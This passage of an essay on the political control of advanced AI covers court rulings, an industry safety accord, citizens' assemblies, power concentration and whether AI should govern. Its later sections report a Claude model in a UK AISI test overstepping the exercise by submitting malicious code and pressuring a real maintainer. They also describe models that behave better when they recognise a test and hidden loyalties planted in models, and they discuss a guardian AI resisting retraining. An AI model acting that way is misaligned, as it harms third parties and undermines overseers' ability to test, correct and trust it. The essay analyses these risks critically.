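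Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms, because it lists manipulation alongside sabotage. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

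Both courts ruled on what officials may do to a company that disagrees with them, not on who ought to control military AI. That question matters a great deal in practice because a developer can act as a check on the government only if it can withstand the consequences of refusing.

### The White House commitment

If governments may abuse AI, one option is to let its developers supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord to do this (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing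 it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Under this plan each company writes its own controls, chooses who audits them and decides what to do about the findings. The independent auditor is the strongest part of the plan, but an auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to oversee auditors, but the accord has no equivalent.

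Self-restraint sometimes works. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. But Duball also cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff warnings about security months before one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders cannot tell in advance whether a company will act on such concerns or ignore them.

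Google tried outside supervision in 2019. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of its AI company DeepMind, describes the attempt in an interview quoted in Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* Google appointed a board of nine independent members, who could not block a technology and saw only what the company chose to show them. Critics campaigned against one member, a conservative, for her remarks about gay and transgender people. Other members resigned, the board collapsed within about a week, and Google's leaders lost interest in the idea. A company can drop voluntary supervision whenever it becomes awkward. The episode also shows that people who want the public to have a say may not tolerate the views a representative group would bring.

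Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, criticises both parties to the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up an industry body to coordinate safety testing, modelled on the one that American stockbrokers fund to regulate themselves. A government agency oversees the brokers' body, but nobody would oversee the new one. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several of the signatories, and days after the signing Trump put the commission's chairman on a new AI task force. Austin thinks the government can now approve the cooperation it likes and threaten to punish the rest, including any joint slowdown. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development.

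### A citizens' assembly for AI

Hélène Landemore, who defends lawmaking by randomly chosen citizens, wants to apply the idea to AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang begin by asking why the race to build more powerful AI continued after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all agreed in September 2026 that it should slow down. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a situation described by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter will chase one if he doubts that the others will stay.

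Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, that racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and that slowing down alone is worth nothing. If *q* is the chance that all the others slow down, a company should slow down when

10*q* > 6,

which means when *q* is above 60%. With four rivals who are each 90% likely to keep their word, *q* is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and slowing down is the better bet. If each is 85% likely, *q* drops to 52% and everybody races. Small doubts about each rival can therefore wreck an agreement that all of them want.

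Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need to be reassured more than coerced. Amodei and Altman have promised to let outside evaluators inspect their systems, but evaluators who are hired by a company and apply its own definition of danger will not convince its rivals. An assembly that belongs to no company or country might be more credible.

The proposal depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing while the others slow down were worth 12, each company would do better by racing, whatever its rivals did, and trust would not help. Some leaders appear to see the race this way. Asked about cooperating with China, Trump said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." An assembly could not change his mind by showing that China had slowed down, because that would increase the American lead.

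Membership would also be contentious. An assembly of 1,000 that matched the world's population would have about 350 members from China and India and only about 40 from the United States. Many members would come from countries where criticising the government is dangerous, so it would be hard to keep the assembly independent.

In August, Landemore had set out a three-stage plan. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and produce a draft global constitution within months. People from around the world would then revise it in online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could ratify, amend or replace the text. No court could enforce the result, but she expects it to gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

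Landemore acknowledges that the first stage has a weakness, because the companies' own models would summarise the public's views. She cites an Economist investigation of 25 leading models, some of which were more secular or individualist than any society in a survey of 88 countries. Using several rival models would help only if they did not share a slant.

Masley doubts that a majority should choose a model's values at all. He compares this to letting a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim vote on whether to allow a mosque. He thinks citizens should have a say over dangers that AI imposes on everyone, but shouldn't vote to make every product reflect the majority's beliefs. This is a good objection to one constitution for all models, but a weaker one to consulting the public, since a company that sets its model's values alone also imposes them on its users. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner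 organisation trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans, and by Landemore's account it was less biased in some respects than the standard version.

An assembly also needs a task that suits its pace. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens set limits on officials before an emergency and judge afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to settle whether the military may use AI to analyse phone records. Under this approach, a panel of Americans could have spent months considering that question.

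### Many holders or one

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes in his July 2026 post *All Watched Over* that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", whether a government, a safety-conscious company or the AI itself. He rejects the view that only governments and a few companies should have access to advanced AI. He compares today's data centres to the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which gave way to personal computers, but he admits that AI systems are getting bigger.

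Barak works on AI safety, accepts that the risks are real and supports safeguards, provided that people test both against evidence. He complains that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorists, to justify taking away too much freedom. He credits America's success to checks and balances rather than to saintly presidents, which is close to Madison's position. He doesn't address the hardest part of the question, which is how widely to distribute the weights of the most powerful models.

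A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that 1,000 people or organisations each control a powerful system and that each has a 0.1% chance of gravely misusing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A single holder with the same character has only a 0.1% chance of misusing the system, but could do far more harm with it. The comparison depends on the kind of harm. A would-be tyrant is more dangerous with all the power than with a thousandth of it, whereas someone who uses AI to design a deadly virus may need only one system. Suppose abuse of power does 1 unit of harm if the holder is small and 10,000 if there is only one holder, while a pandemic does 10,000 whoever starts it and can happen only once.

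| | 1,000 holders | One holder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one grave misuse | 63% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm from abuse of power | 1 | 10 |
| Expected harm from a pandemic | About 6,300 | 10 |

Sharing power is safer in the second row and far more dangerous in the third. The single holder may be worse than average, because power attracts some people for bad reasons and can corrupt others. If that holder's chance of misuse were 5%, the expected harm in the single-holder column would rise from 10 to 500. That would strengthen the case for sharing power where the danger is tyranny, but a pandemic would still be much more likely with 1,000 holders than with one. The other holders might use their systems for defence. If they stopped nine attempts in ten, the chance of a successful misuse would fall from 63% to about 10%.

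People already misuse open-weight models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found on a single dark-web forum nearly 3,000 AI-made images of child sexual abuse that broke British law. Offenders were making such images with software they could download and run privately. That year criminals also sold WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails that was reportedly based on an open model. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama for military intelligence. Meta's licence banned military use, but the company could not withdraw the copy.

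Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Because the model was closed, Anthropic could see what they were doing and ban their accounts. These cases are evidence of frequent harm that societies can survive, but they give little indication of what people could do with much stronger models, which the third row of the table depends on.

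Letting people use a model is safer than giving them its weights. If several competing companies let the public use their models, millions of people benefit and no company has a monopoly, while each can still watch for dangerous requests. But if one person in a million would use AI for mass murder, a billion users include about 1,000 such people, so the safeguards have to work almost every time. The companies also keep the power to decide how to build the models.

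### When rulers need fewer people

Popper noted that even a tyrant depends on helpers, who may refuse an order, work slowly or warn the public. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar argues that AI could remove this check by replacing the helpers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A small group with enough AI workers could carry out projects on this scale without persuading anyone else that they were a good idea.

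Suppose that an illegal seizure of power needs 50 people, and that each independently has a 5% chance of refusing to help or exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If obedient AI systems replace 45 of them, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%, even though the remaining five people are no worse than before. Real conspirators recruit people they trust, so 8% is probably too low, but the chance would clearly still rise.

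Hadshar describes three ways in which someone might gain control of a country's military AI:

- Officials could have it trained to obey a particular leader instead of the law.
- A developer could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the later systems it helped to build.
- A country or company with a large lead in hacking could take over many systems at once.

The first two depend on access to how the system is built, which elections and contracts barely affect. Voters cannot see a hidden loyalty in a model's weights the way they can see that a general has become too close to the president, and Hadshar warns that even expert testers might miss it.

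AI could also weaken the economic reasons for rulers to care about the public. Governments need healthy, educated workers because those workers pay taxes. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. Elections would still give it a reason to listen to them, but Hadshar worries that very rapid change could make a four-year election cycle too slow, and that the people who control AI systems could shape what voters read and hear.

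None of this is certain. Hadshar notes that competition could keep AI widely available, that AI might make governments more transparent, and that coups almost never succeed in mature democracies. Most powerful people would also lose if one rival took all the power, so they have a strong reason to prevent it. Most of the available remedies replace the lost human check with one designed for the purpose. A state could require several people from different institutions to approve any major use of military AI, train the systems to refuse illegal orders, and let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties. Following Madison's advice to set ambition against ambition, it could choose auditors who would gain from finding them.

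This argument changes the choice between elected governments and companies. Citizens can trust an elected government partly because it can do little without many people's cooperation. A government that no longer needed that cooperation would be harder to remove, even if it had won its last election fairly. The same would apply to a company whose AI systems had replaced most of the employees who might have objected.

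### Distrusting other people's values

Many people who fear AI reason that an extremely powerful system with slightly wrong values would be disastrous, because it would pursue them to an extreme. The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* that this reasoning also applies to people. Humans have different values from one another, and a person with that much power could pursue their own to an extreme.

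Suppose Anna and Ben have 100 units of resources to divide between freedom and comfort. Anna thinks a good society needs both, so she scores an outcome by multiplying freedom by comfort. An even split is best for her and scores 2,500. Ben adds the two but gives comfort 10% more weight. If laws and neighbours let him move only 5 units away from an even split, the result is 45 units of freedom and 55 of comfort, which Anna scores at 2,475, just 1% below her best. But if Ben has total control, he puts all 100 units into comfort, and Anna's score is zero. While Ben's power is limited, they might not notice for decades how much their disagreement could matter.

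Ben is competent and sincerely wants to make the world better, so by most standards he is worthy of power. Giving him enough power to impose his idea of a better world without anyone else's agreement would still be dangerous. The usual complaint that most people are unworthy of power does not cover this danger.

One good reply is that most people care about what others want and would not remake the world according to a formula. Another is that reflection might bring people's values closer together. But anyone who relies on these replies should explain why they don't apply to AI systems, which learn largely from human writing. The original argument may exaggerate how much harm small differences do, in which case there is less reason to fear either Ben or AI systems.

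Anna does better by sharing power with Ben under the law than by trying to seize control before he does, even though the argument, taken at face value, could encourage everyone to try. An even chance of total control for her or for Ben is worth 1,250 to her, about half of what she gets from sharing. Ben has less reason to share because he would lose little under Anna's rule. By his own scoring, he would take the gamble unless he stood to lose a lot in the fight for control. Any arrangement for sharing control of AI therefore has to restrain people who would rather gamble, including some who mean well.

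## Whether AI systems that judge better should govern

Some people who trust neither governments nor companies with powerful AI would rather let the AI systems themselves govern. The merit principle seems to support them:

1. Power should go to whoever is most worthy of it.
2. AI systems will become more competent at governing than any human.
3. They will use power in good faith.
4. Therefore, AI systems should govern.

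The first premise depends on the idea that being worthy of power gives someone a right to it, which Estlund denies. The other two are predictions about technology, and people would need good evidence for both before acting on the conclusion.

Critics use the term "handoverism" for the view that humanity will or should hand control of its future to AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes several versions from an essay by the American blogger Scott Alexander. In one, an AI called President Claude wins an election. In another, the "Parliament of Angels", every citizen has an AI representative that studies each issue for thousands of hours and then votes as that citizen would. In the most extreme version, people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

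The Parliament of Angels is closer to democracy than to rule by AI, because every citizen still has an equal vote. It resembles Brennan's simulated oracle and has a similar weakness, since nobody can check how a citizen would have voted after thousands of hours of study.

### Competence where nobody can check the answer

The clearest evidence of AI's competence comes from fields where people can check its answers. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so mathematicians do not have to trust the AI that wrote them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that breakthroughs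 in mathematics and reasoning have convinced industry insiders that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, is imminent.

Politics has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose that one flood defence costs £200 million more than another and would prevent 50 more deaths. An AI system might forecast both figures perfectly, and engineers could later compare them with what happened. But the more expensive defence is better only if preventing a death is worth more than £4 million, and a record of accurate forecasts can't settle whether it is. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that there is no established science of what goal a society should optimise for.

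Mills reports that supporters of handing decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. AI and human drivers can be compared this way because cars make millions of similar trips and everyone agrees that crashes are bad. Governments make far fewer decisions of any one kind. If an AI system were right 80% of the time and ministers 70%, a standard statistical test would need about 290 decisions by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is feasible for parking permits but not for wars.

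An AI system could be the best judge of political questions even if nobody could prove it. But anyone who wants to put it in power on merit has to show that it is the best judge, just as Brennan has to show that a voter exam would improve elections. For now, the evidence supports relying on AI for proofs and some forecasts much more than for choosing a country's goals.

### What METR found about good faith

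The counterpart of bad faith in an AI system is misalignment, which means having aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. It claimed that the models probably could not do much in secret, that the misalignment Anthropic knew about would do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely.

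METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

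METR's reason for reassurance, that AI systems have limited abilities, doesn't help the case for letting AI govern. The argument from merit applies only once AI systems are more capable than people. By then, nobody can rely on their limited abilities for safety, and bad aims that may be harmless in a weak system could be disastrous.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

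A test in July gave a more direct reason for doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

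The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Similarly, the Ukrainian law students who cheated at dice scored well on a questionnaire about public service. An interview is therefore a poor test of good faith for both AI systems and people.

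Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their improvement may be real, or they may behave better only when they recognise a test, much as people who want office have reason to act virtuously until they get it.

Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned system can recognise the test. Suppose that a new system has a 90% chance of being aligned and that an aligned system passes the test 99% of the time. If a misaligned system passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the system is aligned to about 99%. If a misaligned system can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to about 91%. In an earlier example, it made sense to give an official unchecked power only if the official had more than a 95% chance of being worthy, and only the first of these results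 would meet that standard.

Better tests may come, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are currently no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on safety benchmarks.

### When citizens cannot follow the ruler's reasons

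Suppose researchers solved these problems, so that a competent and well-meaning AI system could govern. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) asks whether its authority could be legitimate. Rost argues that theories of government assume a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled, which he calls cognitive comparability. A citizen could follow a judge's 200-page opinion with enough effort, but some of a superintelligent system's reasons might be beyond anyone's understanding.

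Rost distinguishes this problem from ordinary secrecy. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. Defendants cannot see how it works because its developer treats the method as a trade secret, but the method is simple enough that people could understand it if the developer published it. Better inspection tools could similarly reveal an AI system's hidden reasoning, but they would not help if people could see every step and still not follow it.

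To give AI rule a fair chance, Rost considers a modest version. The system tries to do its job, which is limited to something like checking that countries obey a treaty. Elected governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or replace the system, and must regularly decide whether to renew its authority. He still finds that this version seriously fails four of his six requirements for good government. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, the danger that the system's powers will spread and the danger of depending on a single system. The other two concern legitimacy and freedom from domination, and Rost thinks they need new political theory.

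Accountability is the clearest difference between delegating power to a central bank and delegating it to an AI system. A central bank must publish information, answer questions from legislators and accept that politicians can replace its head. If each of these checks independently caught 70% of abuses, together they would catch about 97%. But all three depend on somebody outside the bank being able to judge its work. If overseers cannot tell whether an AI system's decisions are good, all three checks fail together, because the overseers cannot interpret what it publishes, assess its answers or know when to replace it.

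Popper's theory of democracy suggests that citizens could hold an AI ruler to account without understanding its reasons, since voters can dismiss a government for bad results. People can see that prices are rising, for example, even though few of them can follow a central bank's models.

Rost accepts that judging by results is the most promising way to justify AI authority, but he sees two difficulties. The system's actions may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It may also understand the measures of success better than its overseers do, which would let it improve the figures without improving people's lives. Chinese local officials already manipulate the statistics that decide their promotion, and a superintelligent system could presumably do it much better.

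People must also be able to enforce a ruler's removal. In 458 BC, Rome made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis, and he resigned after 16 days. The law limited his rule to six months, he cared about his reputation, and other Romans could have punished him for staying on. Overseers might be unable to punish or remove an AI system far more capable than they are. Rost notes that such a system might accept correction willingly, because it saw the value of keeping people's trust. People would then be free only because the system chose to let them be. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, even when the ruler never abuses its power.

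A patient can validly consent to an operation she does not understand if she knows the main risks, and a country could likewise consent to an AI ruler by voting for one. But the patient can change surgeons next time. Citizens who voted for a ruler they could never remove would also be deciding for their children, who could not reverse the decision.

A critic could object that Rost was bound to reach this result, because he took his requirements from democratic theory and applied them to a ruler that no democracy could understand. He replies that existing institutions meet the same requirements unevenly, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and emergency powers doing badly on limits. This reply is only partly convincing, since humans run all those institutions. Someone who cares only about results could reject the requirement that citizens understand their ruler's reasons,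 but would still need an independent way to measure the results, which is the hardest part to supply.

Citizens might use other AI systems to check the ruling AI's work and explain it in simpler terms. This would be useful if the systems came from different developers and made different mistakes. Systems trained on the same data might share errors, as voters who follow the same commentator do.

### Advice, revocable delegation and irrevocable rule

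The argument for AI rule is much stronger for some kinds of power than for others, depending mostly on what people can do when the system makes a mistake.

| Arrangement | Example | What people can do about a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An AI system forecasts the effects of a tax before parliament votes on it | Ignore the advice |
| Revocable delegation | An AI system sets interest rates to meet a target that parliament chose | Reverse the decision or replace the system |
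| Irrevocable rule | An AI system governs and nobody can switch it off | Nothing, unless the system agrees |

Suppose an AI system has a 95% chance of being a good ruler, who does 1 unit of good a year, and a 5% chance of being a bad one, who does 20 units of harm a year. If it rules for 50 years and can't be removed, the expected value is 47.5 − 50 = −2.5 units. If people would notice a bad ruler and remove it after one year, the expected value is 47.5 − 1 = 46.5 units. The system is equally worthy in both cases, so the difference comes from people's ability to remove a bad ruler.

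In practice, it is harder to keep AI advice separate from AI decisions than to define the difference. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, but could not let it determine the sentence. This limit works only if judges use their own judgement, because a judge who follows the program every time has delegated the decision to it, even if the law treats its output as advice.

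Rost describes three ways delegated power could grow. Legislatures might keep giving a successful system more to do, a crisis might push the system beyond its mandate, and the boundaries of its task might be unclear from the start. Every step could be democratic and sensible. If a government handed over 5% of its remaining decisions each year, it would still make most of its original decisions after 13 years but only about a third after 21.

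A government can also lose the ability to take back decisions it has handed to AI. If no officials still know how to run a power grid, a legal right to switch off the system that runs it is of little use. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. To be able to take decisions back, a state would have to keep training people to do the work and sometimes make them do it, as airlines do with pilots who normally use an autopilot. This costs money and gives up some of the benefit of using AI.

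### The quarrel of November 2026

A public quarrel in November 2026 centred on the difference between delegating tasks and giving up power. On the 25th, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

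Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said publicly in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, but Axios stood by its report. According to Castro, Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that faster or more efficient decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposed letting AI govern but supported letting it do many tasks by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

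Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that one could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Both could be partly right, since Mills's strongest claim was about employees, whose views may differ from their chief executive's.

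Rival executives had defended human control earlier in November, before the report appeared. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also rejected one. In his reply to Axios, Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans without changing their products. He had a point, because all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision.

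Many people in the industry seem to expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls this the "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). One developer told Teslo, in *Handing over humanity* (2026), that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. This argument does not rest on merit, and it would fail if people could avoid both outcomes, for example by not building superintelligence.

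Five days after the Axios report, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed his government to the opposite principle, saying that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and that elected governments must shape AI's future (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. He also wants developers to disclose risks, independent experts to check their work, and the public to be confident that AI does good.

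Burnham's principle forbids irrevocable rule by AI but leaves open how much governments may delegate to it. Amodei could accept this principle. It may also require more than current technology can deliver. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that remains true, following the principle could mean not building such systems. Mowshowitz thinks this is the only alternative better than a handover, because every other plan he has seen would be worse or would fail.

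### An AI that protects democracy

A superintelligent system under one person's control could let that person defeat the army and ignore the courts. One proposed solution is to build a system whose only role is to protect liberal democracy, while people still choose their government. It would refuse to help cancel an election or imprison critics, whoever gave the order, and it would stop anyone else from doing either.

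Such a guardian would have to resist retraining, since a would-be tyrant would try that first, but it would also resist honest attempts to correct its mistakes. So its designers would have to define democracy correctly before switching it on. If Americans had built one in 1900 and taught it that democracy meant the voting rules of the time, it might have blocked votes for women. A guardian built today might treat a legislature chosen by lot as a coup, or prevent a country from postponing an election during an invasion.

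Somebody would also have to choose the guardian's aims. Unless a law gave the choice to others, a small team at one company or government agency would probably make it. Nobody would have elected this team, but its decisions could bind everyone long after its members had retired or died. They would have more power over the future than any president, whose power passes to a successor.

A legislature could require developers to publish how they train such systems, let outsiders inspect the process and put the systems' aims to a public vote. It would have to act before the systems became too powerful to oversee. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Amodei has suggested representative governments could contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this today because legislation is so slow. Lovely objects that a democratic process would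 start with whether to build such AI at all, and that no public has had that choice.

A more modest version is easier to defend. An AI system could refuse to take part in a coup without trying to stop one, and could let people switch it off or retrain it, like a soldier who disobeys an illegal order but does not seize command. This would restore some of the protection that people lose when rulers no longer need human helpers, and the system's designers could still correct their mistakes. But a tyrant who controlled the training could also train the system not to refuse, so other people would still have to restrict who can build and train it.
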